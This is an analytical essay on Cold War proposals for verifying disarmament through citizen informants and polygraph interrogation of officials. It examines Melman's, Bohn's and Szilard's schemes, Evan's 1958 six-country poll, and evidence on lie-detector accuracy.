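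The Espionage Act made it a crime to knowingly pass national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it. Without a change in the law, the machinist might have gone to prison for writing to the inspectorate. Congress could have removed this danger by making the inspectorate a lawful recipient. A treaty might have done the same, since American courts rank treaties equally with Acts of Congress and follow whichever is later. But courts will not enforce some treaties until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. Congress would also have needed to protect people who honestly mistook a lawful secret for a violation and reported it.

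A duty to report had some precedent in federal law, which already punished people who knew of a serious federal crime and concealed it. But the courts generally required some act of concealment beyond silence, so a law that punished silence alone would have gone further.

It might also have conflicted with the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from forcing people to incriminate themselves. The machinist had helped to make the forbidden part, so a court might well have excused him from reporting it. Congress could probably have avoided this problem by promising not to prosecute. In *Ullmann v. United States* (1956), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the government compel testimony in national security cases in return for immunity.

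An American promise of immunity would not necessarily have bound the international courts Melman had in mind, so the treaty would have needed a matching guarantee. There were also limits to what a treaty could do. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Supreme Court ruled that the military could not court-martial soldiers' wives abroad on capital charges, and four justices wrote that no agreement with another country could free the government from the Constitution. The United States could therefore have protected informants and changed its secrecy laws fairly easily, but it would have been much harder to put Americans on trial before a foreign court without a jury.

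Trade secrets were another obstacle, since a helpful letter might describe an employer's process. Melman thought firms stayed ahead more through their ability to produce new knowledge than through particular secrets. He acknowledged that companies would still want protection, and relied on the inspectorate's character and internal checks to provide it.

### Bohn's penalties and telephone offices

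*Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals* (Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues, 1982), a catalogue for Canada's defence department, summarises the stronger measures for citizen reporting that Bohn proposed in his 1961 chapter. Bohn hoped to hear from people such as guards, clerks, accountants and pilots. He suggested that governments might have to encourage the public to take part, and that the law could punish people who withheld information and reward those who reported it.

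Portnoy doubted that a penalty would achieve much. He expected people facing contradictory government policies to do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation. A cheating government would also be unlikely to prosecute people for keeping its secret. The penalty might have been more useful against a company or group of officers cheating without the government's approval.

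Bohn also wanted safe channels. The telephone offices that Portnoy credits to him were meant to work despite wiretapping. They would have let an inspector question the machinist during his call without asking his name.

The inspectorate could stage "dummy" violations from time to time to find out whether people would report them. This would be a more demanding test than Melman's letters, which check only the post, because it would also show whether workers notice the signs and act on them. The violations would have to be realistic, with managers pressing for silence as they would in a real conspiracy, or the results would look too good.

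In a paper for a December 1962 symposium, Bohn adapted the idea to a ban on nuclear tests. Crawford and colleagues describe a limited public reporting system with incentives and guarantees of safety. Scientists from different countries would also do nuclear research together, and any who wanted to report a violation could receive asylum.

### Szilard's million dollars

In *On Disarmament*, a paper for a meeting of the Pugwash scientists' movement, Szilard (1961) argued that no treaty could list a safeguard against every evasion. He therefore thought the treaty should let the United States, the Soviet Union or China halt disarmament whenever it doubted that the others were complying. Each would then have a reason to convince the others of its honesty, and could choose how to do so.

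Under Szilard's proposal, for example, an American president could broadcast an appeal to the public. He would admit that over-zealous officials might have hidden weapons and call on citizens, especially scientists and engineers, to look for them as a patriotic duty. This asks more of people than Melman did, who wanted them to report violations but not to search for them. It may still be easier to accept, because the president would be telling informants that they were helping their own government, whereas Melman appealed to a loyalty above the nation.

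Anyone who disclosed a major violation would receive $1 million, tax-free, and could take the money abroad. In the same year, Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, proposed a reward of at least $100,000, with sanctuary abroad for informants and their families.

Szilard gave fuller terms in his 1961 story about dolphins, where Russian scientists propose them for their own country:

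- The international control commission would have offices in every Russian city, where an informant could walk in with his whole family and make a statement.
- If the commission found that the statement revealed a violation, the Russian government would deposit $1 million with it immediately. The government could recover the money only by proving that the information was false.
- An informant could leave with his family. If he stayed, he would report to the commission every six months to show that he was alive and free, and collect an instalment of his award each time.
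- Arresting or shooting an informant would count as a violation of the treaty, and anyone who reported it would earn another $1 million.

Portnoy called this a grant of asylum. But under the Russian scientists' proposal, the informant would be relying on his own government's promise to let him leave, just after accusing officials of cheating. Portnoy found it hard to imagine how anyone could deliver the rewards or protect the right to travel against a hostile government. The six-monthly visits would partly address this, because the commission would notice if an informant disappeared. His disappearance would warn other countries, but the commission might discover it too late to help him.

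Szilard also thought that people would soon tire of looking for bombs if nobody had hidden any. He therefore suggested a "game" in which the American government hid some bombs and rockets. Committees of three to seven people would each hide one, and could lie, cheat or threaten to keep it secret. Members would receive a yearly bonus equal to their salaries for as long as it stayed hidden, and citizens who found one would receive a substantial reward.

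For each hidden weapon, the government would give the control commission a sealed envelope describing where and how the committee had hidden it. The government would mix in envelopes containing blank sheets. When somebody found a weapon, the government would identify the matching envelope, and a weapon without an envelope would be evidence of cheating. Other countries could open a random sample of the remaining envelopes to estimate how many weapons people had failed to find.

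For example, suppose the commission starts with 200 envelopes and citizens find 80 weapons in a year, leaving 120 envelopes. If a sample of 50 contains 8 descriptions and 42 blanks, about 16 percent of the remaining envelopes contain descriptions, so roughly 19 weapons are still hidden. Citizens would have found about four-fifths of all the weapons.

Szilard argued that a government would be no better at hiding illegal bombs than at hiding those in the game. This is the weak point of an ingenious idea, because a government that was really cheating could choose more loyal people and better sites than it had given the committees. The game's results would then make the search look more effective than it was. On the other hand, the game would make finding bombs an ordinary patriotic activity, and a citizen who found a real violation might report it without realising that it was one.

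Melman's 1958 plan is the most modest of these, but he soon adopted some of the other measures. In a 1962 chapter that Crawford and colleagues summarise, he proposed punishing failure to report and offering rewards. He also wanted the inspectorate's staff to have diplomatic immunity so that they could protect informants. He suggested linking the inspectorate to libraries and information centres open to anyone, so that informants would have an ordinary reason to visit.

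| Measure | Melman, 1958 | Bohn, 1961 | Szilard, 1961 | Melman, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for silence | None | Yes | None | Yes |
| Reward | None | Yes | $1 million | Yes |
| Main channel | Post | Telephone offices | Walk-in offices | Post |
| Protection | Inspectorate's protection, help in moving abroad | Anonymity, safe channels | Permission to leave, or regular checks for those who stay | Inspectorate's protection, help in moving abroad |
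| Test of the system | Test letters | Dummy violations | Hidden-weapons game | Test letters |

### What Melman claimed for the scheme

Melman claimed that reporting would help inspectors detect violations, and that even "rather few people" willing to talk would be a powerful help if inspectors could follow up on their reports. He also expected the possibility of disclosure to deter secret production "in some measure".

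Melman's broadest claim was that inspection by the people, "to the extent that it is workable", could support technical inspection, fill its gaps and assure people everywhere that nobody was violating the treaty. He added that the limitations of inspecting materiel would then no longer restrict the efficiency of inspection. This is almost true by definition, because it assumes that inspection by the people fills the gaps. Melman did not estimate how well it would work.

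He made a stronger claim in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the same year, writing that a single leak would be "sufficient to frustrate" the use of a secret stockpile (quoted in Bansak 2012). A leak could reveal that the stockpile existed, but inspectors would still have to reach the weapons before anybody used them.

The two-page summary that closes the General Report does not mention inspection by the people. Melman doubted that physical checks on production could defeat a well-supported conspiracy, so it is unclear how much of his main finding he thought would hold if citizens kept quiet.

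## Would people have reported their own country?

Melman's main evidence that citizens would speak up was the opinion poll Evan ran for him in March 1958. In each of six countries, at least half of respondents said they would report secret weapons-making to an international inspectorate.

Evan meant the poll to explore supranationalism, the view that individuals have rights and duties towards a body above the nation. He thought most people would find this idea demanding, because they might have to give evidence against a friend, a neighbour or their own government.

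### Three questions in six countries

Interviewers spoke to 3,629 people in person. George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion ran the poll in the United States, and its affiliates ran it in Britain (the British Institute of Public Opinion), France (the Institut Français d'Opinion Publique), West Germany (Emnid) and India (the Indian Institute of Public Opinion). All of them conducted their interviews between 7 and 13 March. The research department of the newspaper *Yomiuri* ran the poll in Japan from 13 to 29 March.

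The interviewers asked:

1. Would you favour or oppose a "world-wide organization" that made sure, by regular inspections, that no nation, "including Russia and the United States", made atom bombs, hydrogen bombs and missiles?
2. If this organisation existed, would you favour or oppose "making it each person's duty" to report any secret attempt to make such weapons?
3. If you yourself knew that "someone" in your country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, would you report this to the organisation's office there?

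Evan expected support to fall from each question to the next. Approving of inspection requires nothing of a respondent, but a legal duty might one day apply to him, and the last question is about what he would do.

| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
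| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |

The last column shows high scores. Evan gave each person one point for every yes and called three points a high score.

Support fell as Evan expected in Britain, France, West Germany and India, but in the United States it rose at every step. It also rose slightly in Japan between the question about a duty to report and the one about personal willingness. Evan didn't comment on the rise in Japan, which amounts to about six people.

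Melman wrote that a majority in each country was prepared to cooperate with inspection by the people. This slightly overstates support in Britain, where only half said they would report a violation and fewer than half said yes to every question. Portnoy later exaggerated further, writing that "a large majority within each nation" was willing to take part personally.

### Who the interviewers reached

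In Britain, France and West Germany, the pollsters used quota samples. They sent interviewers to between 52 and 80 places in each country to find set proportions of people by characteristics such as age, sex and occupation. A quota sample can match the population on these characteristics and still miss people who are rarely at home or dislike talking to strangers. The American method gave interviewers less choice. The institute divided the United States into 26 regions and then into small areas, down to single blocks in the larger cities. Each of its 160 interviewers had a fixed starting point and walking direction.

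If these had been simple random samples, chance could have moved the American figure for willingness to report by about 2 points either way, and the Japanese figure by about 5. The polls used quota samples, so these margins don't strictly apply, but they show roughly how much less precise the small polls were.

The Indian sample had a more obvious problem. The pollsters drew names from electoral registers that listed few women, so they interviewed 189 men and only 61 women. Sixty-nine percent of the men said they would report a violation, compared with 44 percent of the women. Giving the sexes equal weight lowers the Indian figure from 63 percent to about 57. The poll also covered only Uttar Pradesh, West Bengal and Delhi, which together held about a quarter of India's population.

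In Japan, *Yomiuri* used quotas in six cities and the countryside around them. Its sample had too few manual workers, country people and people over fifty, and 43 percent were college graduates. It's hard to say which way this skewed the result. Of the manual workers it did reach, 92 percent were willing to report, compared with 81 percent of everyone else. But there were only 47 of them, and more than half were fishermen. Evan thought that fishermen might be especially aware of radioactive fallout, and he was probably right, since an American hydrogen-bomb test had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954.

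Better samples would probably have changed these figures by several points but not the overall pattern. A more serious gap is that Evan could not poll anyone in the Soviet Union or its allies, the countries whose compliance worried Western governments most.

### Why Americans were so willing

Some respondents explained their answers. Americans who opposed inspection often said that the Russians "couldn't be trusted", while those who would report a violation talked about obeying the law. One said, "If it's a law, it's a citizen's duty to report". Evan found this theme much less often in the other countries. He concluded that Americans particularly valued being law-abiding, and quoted the British writer James Bryce, who had said much the same about them in 1888.

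The high scores support him up to a point. In the United States, 80 percent said they would report a violation, but only 56 percent said yes to all three questions. So 24 percent of Americans said they would report to the inspectorate even though they had not supported its creation, the duty to report, or both. The gap was 11 points in Japan and 2 to 6 points elsewhere. Many Americans were apparently willing to report a bomb-maker in their own country whatever they thought of international inspection.

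Evan also tried the questions on two groups of New Yorkers whose views he thought he knew. One was 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned for international control of atomic weapons for over ten years. The other was 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation that stressed patriotism and military strength. If the questions measured supranationalism, the scientists should have scored much higher, and they did. Twenty-five scientists (78 percent) answered yes to every question, compared with 26 Legionnaires (34 percent).

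The groups differed less on whether they would report a violation themselves. Eighty-four percent of the scientists and 59 percent of the Legionnaires said they would. Evan was surprised that so many Legionnaires said yes. He acknowledged that supranationalism was "not necessarily a dominant meaning" of the answers, and that people facing an unfamiliar question may have relied on general ideas about peace or legal duty.

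Eighty percent of the American public were willing to report, almost as many as among the scientists. Public support for inspection itself was 27 points lower than the scientists'. The high score therefore seems a reasonable measure of support for international control, but willingness to report is a poor one, at least in the United States.

Respect for the law helps an inspectorate less if the government itself is cheating, because secrecy laws would give a law-abiding worker a legal reason to keep quiet as well as one to report. Evan's question did not require anyone to choose between these reasons.

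### Scientists and engineers

Melman was especially interested in scientists and engineers, who were more likely than most people to understand what they were working on. Across the six countries, 84 percent of them said they would report a violation, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. Sixty-seven percent said yes to all three questions, compared with 55 percent of everyone else. Evan suggested that this was because they knew better what the weapons could do, and because scientists were used to communicating across borders.

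Only 51 respondents were scientists or engineers, so the 84 percent represents 43 people. Even so, a 15-point gap between them and everyone else would be unlikely to arise by chance in a random sample. The bigger problem is that Evan pooled the countries and did not say where the 51 lived. The 69 percent for everyone else includes about a thousand Britons, only half of whom were willing. If most of the scientists and engineers were American, they should be compared with other Americans in non-manual jobs, 83 percent of whom were willing. The gap could then be mostly due to nationality rather than a scientific career.

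Manual workers matter at least as much to the scheme, since a machinist may be the first to handle a suspicious part. They were somewhat less willing to report than non-manual workers in the United States (78 percent against 83), Britain (47 against 54), West Germany (71 against 75) and India (59 against 67), and slightly more willing in France. These differences are too small to suggest that an evading country could safely trust its factory workers with the secret and worry only about its engineers.

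### Fear of war

Evan thought that fear of nuclear war helped explain why some countries were keener than others. His interviewers had also asked people how worried they were about a world war with atom and hydrogen bombs. He ranked the countries by the share of people who were "very worried" and compared this with their ranking on high scores. He wrote that the two rankings corresponded "closely".

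| Country | Rank on high scores | Rank on worry | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| West Germany | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| India | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Britain | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. It is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The squared differences add up to 8, so for six countries:

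ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 1 − 48/210 ≈ 0.77

That is a high correlation, but it covers only six countries. Six countries can be ranked in 720 ways, and 37 of these match the other ranking at least this well, so two unrelated rankings would agree this closely about one time in twenty.

West Germany fits worst, because Evan attributed its enthusiasm for inspection partly to its exposure to a Soviet invasion, yet it ranked only fourth on worry about a world war. He gave similar explanations for other countries, such as Japan's memory of Hiroshima and the security Britain felt from having its own nuclear weapons. These explanations are plausible, but they can't be tested because each country has its own.

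He had better evidence from comparing people within each country. In all six, people who worried more about war were more likely to say they would report violations and to have a high score. This comparison included thousands of individuals. It still doesn't prove that fear made people willing to report, because someone who follows news about bombs closely might be both more worried and more interested in controlling them.

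Melman thought that fear produced the evasion mentality and that a good agreement would calm people down. But if fear also makes people willing to report, calmer people might be less inclined to write to the inspectorate, and a successful treaty could lose some of its informants. Evan saw a different risk, that frightened people might look to military alliances for safety instead. Neither man discussed what would happen to reporting after ten quiet years.

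### Who was "someone"?

Portnoy thought Evan's questionnaire was poorly designed. He pointed out that the question about personal willingness mentioned only "someone" trying to make forbidden weapons, so it wasn't clear how many respondents took this to include their own government or a person acting for it. Many could have pictured a criminal gang or a foreign agent, which hardly anyone would object to reporting.

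This is the most damaging criticism of the poll, because Melman considered evasion by a government, or part of one, the more serious danger. The wording of the first two questions does little to answer it, since it mentions nations making weapons and "any attempt" to make them in secret, but not that the respondent's own government might be responsible.

Evan's figures on political parties allow a rough check on whether people pictured their own government breaking the treaty. If they did, those who had voted against that government might have been readier to report it. In Britain, 55 percent of Labour supporters were willing to report a violation, compared with 52 percent of the governing Conservatives' supporters. The opposition Social Democrats in West Germany were 5 points ahead of the Christian Democrats and their allies, and the Japanese Socialists were 5 points ahead of the governing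 Liberal Democrats. In the United States the order was reversed, with 85 percent of Republicans willing under a Republican president and 79 percent of Democrats. Only India had a wide gap, and the opposition group there included only 21 people.

One would expect these small differences if most respondents were not thinking about their government. But the differences could also be small because voters of every party treat national defence as above politics.

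The question was also easy in other ways. It supposed that people "knew" about a violation, whereas a real informant would often have only a suspicion about a few odd parts. It also didn't mention the consequences of reporting, so a respondent interviewed at home had no reason to think about losing his job. Portnoy thought that fear of reprisals could keep people from cooperating, and that even a change in the secrecy laws would probably not protect them from informal pressure or from being shunned by their neighbours.

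Evan could have asked a harder question, such as what a worker should do if his government had ordered him to keep a weapons project secret. But he had only four questions about opinions and seven about people's backgrounds, so he could not vary the wording or measure how strongly people held their views.

### From answers to action

Evan wrote that opinions predict behaviour best when people hold them strongly and consider them important. Because the questions about reporting were new and hypothetical, he inferred that people's opinions on them were probably not very strong, and that nobody could confidently use the high scores to predict what people would do.

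He was nevertheless optimistic, partly because he believed that the answers reflected an underlying commitment to peace and supranationalism, which would deprive a secret arms programme of the nationalist support it needed. This fits poorly with his own finding that many Legionnaires would report a violation even though they did not support international inspection.

His other reason was that a treaty would have the force of law. A law makes people feel that an action is legitimate, and he cited research suggesting that public support for a law tends to grow after it passes. Support for reporting might therefore rise above the level in his poll, "barring government efforts to undermine the agreement". That is a large exception, because a government secretly building missiles would have every reason to undermine the agreement, and the inspectorate would need informants most in that case.

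The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool thought that what people know and value does not determine what they do. He wrote about public opinion in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, but did not discuss Evan's poll. He thought that people without direct experience of a subject rely on everyday comparisons and on their leaders' example. The Americans who told Evan's interviewers that a citizen should report lawbreaking seem to have been making such a comparison.

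Pool observed that Americans wanted peace and knew fairly accurately how destructive hydrogen bombs were, yet remained apathetic about nuclear war. He blamed this partly on President Eisenhower's calm. News of the first Soviet long-range missiles would have seemed much more alarming, he argued, if Eisenhower had responded by putting a third of his bombers in the air and sleeping in a shelter instead of playing golf.

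If Pool was right, Evan's figures could change quickly. A government that planned to cheat might begin by accusing the other side of cheating, and people who would have reported a violation might, months later, call it self-defence. But Pool also thought that leaders are constrained by what they have taught the public to believe. A government that had spent years telling its citizens to report violations would struggle to reverse the message without arousing suspicion.

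Melman also accepted that nobody could assume the same proportions of people would act. But he argued that if even half of those who favoured inspection by the people acted on it, they would be "a source of massive support". Half of those who told Evan they would report a violation would be one in four adults in Britain and about two in five in Japan.

He had no evidence for the figure of one-half, and the true share could be far lower. His argument can still hold, because an inspectorate needs only a few informants. Suppose that one adult in four would report a violation, and that a government's vetting screens out 99 of every 100 potential informants. About 1 in 300 of the people it hires would still be willing to talk. If 200 people know the secret and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 49 percent. If only 20 know, it is about 6 percent.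 Widespread willingness to report would therefore make a large conspiracy risky even after very careful vetting, but a small one could still be fairly safe.

The poll is weaker support for Melman's view that such backing could have thwarted the secret arms-makers in Weimar Germany and Palestine, because Evan asked his respondents about forbidden weapons in general. A German in the 1920s might well have approved of a worldwide ban on secret arms and still have protected his own country's.

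A later survey in Norway produced a similar result. Portnoy, citing the peace researcher Johan Galtung, reported that in 1964 an "overwhelming percentage" of Norwegians favoured inspection by the people and were willing to cooperate personally. He gave no figure, so it is unclear whether the Norwegians were any keener than the West Germans or the Japanese had been. The survey makes it less likely that Evan's results were peculiar to his six countries or to the spring of 1958. But Norway had no nuclear weapons, and few of the Norwegians who said they would cooperate can have expected to see anything to report.

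## Could interrogation show what officials and scientists knew?

Bohn proposed questioning the people most likely to know of a violation. Inspectors would call in officials, officers and scientists, ask whether their country was breaking the treaty, and use a lie detector to help judge the answers.

### Bohn's proposal

Feld (1960), a physicist who surveyed inspection methods for *Daedalus*, thought Bohn's 1956 memorandum was the first systematic appraisal of non-physical inspection. By January 1961 Bohn had moved to Lockheed Electronics and was calling the idea "knowledge detection" instead of "psychological inspection". The new name is more exact, because the inspectors wanted to learn only what an official knew.

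Later that year his seven-page chapter appeared in Brennan's *Arms control, disarmament, and national security* (1961), a collection based on the *Daedalus* issue. The chapter included the measures for ordinary citizens. Bohn's *Whose Nuclear Test* (1963) again discussed a ban on nuclear tests, the subject of his 1962 symposium paper.

Jesse Orlansky's *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (1964) clearly explains how the questioning would work. He wrote it for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon. The report was secret when he finished it in July 1962, and the Defense Department released a version with deletions two years later. Orlansky listed Melman among the writers who had explored Bohn's idea, although Melman's plan relied on volunteers.

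The inspectorate would first list people whose posts should give them knowledge of forbidden work, such as leading scientists, military commanders and politicians. Orlansky thought most of them would be easy to identify. The treaty would let inspectors regularly question some of them, probably chosen at random so that a government could not tell who would be next.

Suppose the inspectorate draws the name of an official who approves purchases for an aircraft ministry. An examiner goes through the questions with him beforehand, so that he understands them and none startles him. Each question must have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether his ministry has ordered parts for long-range missiles since the treaty took effect.

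The examiner then attaches a polygraph, or lie detector. In 1962 it had three sensors: a rubber tube around the chest to follow breathing, a cuff on the arm for blood pressure and pulse, and electrodes on the hand to measure how well the skin conducted electricity. The examiner repeats the questions, mixing those about the treaty with unrelated ones, and checks the chart for stronger reactions to the treaty questions.

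The polygraph records these reactions, but the examiner has to decide what they mean. The psychologist William Marston recognised in 1917 that people probably always react to interrogation, and he expected the reaction to be larger when they lied. But an honest official may react strongly because the question frightens or offends him. Orlansky found no adequate theory for distinguishing such reactions from those caused by lying, and called lie detection "an art and not a science".

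A suspicious polygraph chart would give the inspectorate a reason to visit a particular factory or test site, but the visit would have to produce the evidence of a violation. In the same issue of *Daedalus* as Feld's survey, the lawyer Louis Sohn suggested that inspectors who had used up their quota of visits should have to show an international tribunal reasonable cause to suspect a violation before making another. Polygraph charts probably would not meet that standard. American courts did not accept them as evidence, although some trial judges made an exception when both sides had agreed to the test and the examiner in advance. A disarmament treaty could have included such an agreement.

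### What interrogation could add

The most practical advantage of Bohn's method was that it might reduce site visits, because inspectors could question people in one place instead of travelling all over a country to look at factories. If the answers raised no suspicion, the inspectorate could make fewer visits without losing confidence that the country was complying.

Questioning could also reveal things that instruments would miss. Orlansky gave the example of a remote weapons test too small for the sensors to register. He also mentioned new weapons that nobody had foreseen when the treaty's detection system was built. A radar network designed to detect missiles might not detect whatever replaced them, but an inspector could still ask scientists what they were developing.

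Feld thought that non-physical methods might be most useful for finding hidden stockpiles, a problem Melman's technical contributors had not been able to solve. He had heard estimates from apparently reliable sources of how much of its existing nuclear material the Soviet Union could hide with little chance of discovery. The estimates ranged from enough for about 50 large thermonuclear bombs to enough for about 500. Accounting might narrow that range, but an official who had helped prepare a false declaration would know it was false.

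Orlansky also thought that interrogation could reveal plans and intentions, which usually leave little physical evidence. This advantage is harder to use than the others. Inspectors can search for a hidden missile store if several officials react to a question about it, but they have nothing to search for if the question is whether the government intends to rebuild its missile force next year. Military staffs also prepare plans that their governments never expect to carry out, so an officer might react because he knows of such a plan, even though nobody has decided to break the treaty.

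The method also required more of governments than Melman's did, because they would have to produce their own senior people for questioning by foreigners. In 1963 a writer named Bowen also proposed regular interrogation of prominent scientists and engineers. Portnoy thought this scheme, among others, too intrusive.

A treaty could oblige an official to attend an interrogation, but Orlansky doubted that an examiner could get useful results from someone who refused to cooperate. Feld listed drugs and hypnosis among the techniques worth studying, "if only because so little is known", while warning that constitutions and civilised conduct would limit their use. Orlansky said that some drugs made people more talkative but also more suggestible, so an interrogator could not tell information from nonsense. He also thought it extremely doubtful that anyone could hypnotise a resistant person.

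### Two hundred thousand examinations

Bohn recognised that nobody knew how accurate lie detection was, and he wanted a full research programme. The American government seemed well placed to supply the answer, because Orlansky estimated that its military and security agencies had carried out about 200,000 polygraph examinations in ten years, mostly to screen people for sensitive jobs.

He made nine visits to five government organisations to ask how well these examinations had worked. Those that gave figures said other evidence had confirmed roughly 95 to 97 percent of their judgments, but nobody showed him any records. Two of the five apparently kept no performance data. When he circulated a draft saying so, one examiner replied that the report needed fuller statistical information, which "we both know is either nonexistent or not readily available to you".

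Even good records would have been hard to interpret. An agency that thought an applicant was lying usually rejected him without investigating further, so it never learned whether it had been wrong. A liar who passed the test got the job, and the agency counted him as a success unless he was later caught. Orlansky also found only one researcher, Joseph Kubis, who had studied whether two examiners would interpret the same chart the same way.

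The best figures came from the US Army's military police, who supplied results for 4,622 examinations, mainly in criminal cases:

| Examiner's judgment | Number | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 1,302 | Confession or investigation supported 72.5%; nothing supported 27.5% |
| Truthful | 3,153 | Other evidence contradicted 2.3% |
| Inconclusive | 167 | — |

If everyone whose deception the police could not confirm was honest, the examiners caught about 93 percent of liars and wrongly suspected about 10 percent of honest people. The 93 percent figure is almost certainly too high, because it is calculated as if everyone who passed was honest unless an investigator found otherwise. The 10 percent figure may also be too high, because some people who failed and never confessed may have been guilty.

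It is also unclear how much the polygraph contributed. The military police obtained 438 admissions in the interviews before the test. Orlansky thought that polygraph examiners might just be good interviewers, and that the agencies might have done as well without the instrument. This would not necessarily defeat Bohn's proposal, since an inspectorate could use good interviewers too. But a skilled investigator questioning a soldier suspected of theft has evidence from the scene, while an inspector questioning a sample of officials would often have none. Only 117 of the 4,622 examinations concerned security, and the police did not give separate results for them.

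A private research organisation working for one of the armed services had come closer to what Bohn wanted. It offered its employees a voluntary polygraph test every six months, partly to deter them from leaking secrets. In eight years it carried out 4,573 examinations and reported 27 people to its security office. After investigating, it dismissed seven of them and let the other twenty keep their clearances. Nobody knew how many employees had lied without being detected. Routine questioning can therefore flag very few people, and most of those cases may still lead to no action.

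Orlansky believed that polygraphs "worked" in some sense, but he thought that neither his belief nor the examiners' confidence could substitute for data. In a 1941 memorandum for the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, the psychologist Dael Wolfle had predicted that highly competent operators would be right about 80 percent of the time. His prediction was also a judgment rather than a measurement, based on consultations with fifteen examiners and psychologists.

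### Later research on accuracy

A National Research Council panel reviewed polygraph research in 2003 and found 57 studies good enough to analyse. It concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth much better than chance, but far from perfectly. It thought screening, where the examiner has no particular incident in mind, was probably less accurate. It also considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. Even under a generous assumption about accuracy, a test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people.

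In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer research and found no reason to change the panel's conclusions. Charles Honts and colleagues reached a more favourable view in 2021, after combining a larger number of studies. They disagree partly about which studies to trust. In laboratory experiments, researchers know who lied, but the volunteers have little to lose. Suspects in criminal cases face serious consequences, but researchers often rely on confessions to decide who was guilty, and examiners are more likely to obtain confessions from people they have already judged deceptive.

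Government agencies used polygraphs while the dispute over them was still unsettled. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Use of Polygraph Examinations in the Department of Justice*, 24 federal agencies had polygraph programmes in July 2006 and together employed about 600 examiners.

David Lykken, a psychologist who criticised polygraph testing for much of his career, thought there was better support for using it to test whether someone knew the details of a specific incident. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *David Lykken and the Polygraph*, he stressed that no set of bodily responses corresponds uniquely to deception, but a polygraph may reveal this "guilty knowledge". A detective might ask a suspect whether the stolen money was in a drawer, a suitcase or a car. Someone who knows the answer may react more strongly to the right place,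 which an innocent person has no reason to do.

Bohn's term "knowledge detection" suggests something similar, but an inspectorate would usually lack the kind of detail the detective has, such as where the money was. Its inspectors would still be trying to find out where the missiles are. They could use Lykken's approach if aerial photographs had already narrowed the search to a few sites. Asking generally whether the country is cheating is closer to screening, for which the evidence is weaker.

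### Leads from a group

Orlansky argued that knowledge detection could tolerate a less accurate test than a criminal case could, because a court has to decide whether a particular person is guilty, while the inspectorate would only be looking for leads. These leads would become significant when several people reacted to the same topic. He therefore thought the test's exact accuracy was "not critical". It would mainly affect how many people the inspectors had to question, and would set an upper limit on the method's value.

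Suppose that a country has 1,000 officials on the inspectorate's list and 50 of them know about a secret missile programme. The test flags 80 percent of those who know and 10 percent of those who don't. If inspectors question 100 officials at random, they can expect to reach five who know, and the expected number of flags is:

(5 × 0.8) + (95 × 0.1) = 13.5

If nobody were hiding anything, the expected number of flags would be 10. The standard deviation between samples would be √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, so 13 or 14 flags would not be unusual for an honest country.

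With 400 officials, the expected numbers are 54 flags if the country is cheating and 40 if it isn't. The gap has grown from 3.5 to 14, while the standard deviation has only doubled to 6. The result is now much harder to explain by chance. If the inspectorate sets its threshold for a physical inspection so that an honest country has only about a 4 percent chance of crossing it, its chances are roughly:

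| Officials questioned | Flags expected, honest country | Flags expected, 50 know | Threshold | Chance of detecting the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 13.5 | 16 | 27% |
| 400 | 40 | 54 | 51 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 135 | 117 | 97% |

Questioning four samples of 100 different officials over a year would give about the same information as questioning 400 at once, if the programme continued throughout. Orlansky also thought that standard questions, equipment for testing several people together and automatic processing of the charts could make large samples manageable.

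Orlansky's argument is sound if the inspectorate knows how often honest officials fail the test. If the true rate were 13.5 percent instead of 10, an honest country would produce 54 flags from 400 people, as many as the cheating country in the example. Questioning more people would make this mistake worse, because the inspectorate would become more confident that it had found a violation. The test's accuracy therefore matters more than Orlansky allowed. A mediocre test can be useful, but only if somebody has measured its error rate precisely among people like those on the list.

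The inspectorate might avoid this problem by comparing results. It could question the same kinds of officials every few months and look for an increase in flags, but this would miss a violation that began before the first round, such as a hidden stockpile. The inspectorate could also ask about subjects on which it already knew the truth, and see whether the missile question produced more reactions than those questions did. But officials may find a question about missiles more alarming than one about tanks even when they have nothing to hide.

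A long questionnaire would make false alarms more likely. If the inspectors ask about 20 separate kinds of violation, each with a 4 percent chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, they have about a 56 percent chance of at least one false alarm in an honest country. They would have to either set a higher threshold for each question, which would make real violations harder to detect, or accept that they would often visit sites needlessly.

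Even if the test correctly showed that a country was cheating, it would be poor evidence of which officials knew. Of the 54 officials flagged in the cheating country, 38 know nothing about the missiles. This is tolerable if the only consequence is a visit to a factory, but their own government might treat a failed test as evidence that an official had given away a secret. The 16 who did know would be in more danger. An official in Bohn's scheme would need protection at least as much as a volunteer who writes to Melman's inspectorate, because the volunteer has chosen to take a risk, while the official's pulse might reveal a secret he is trying to keep.

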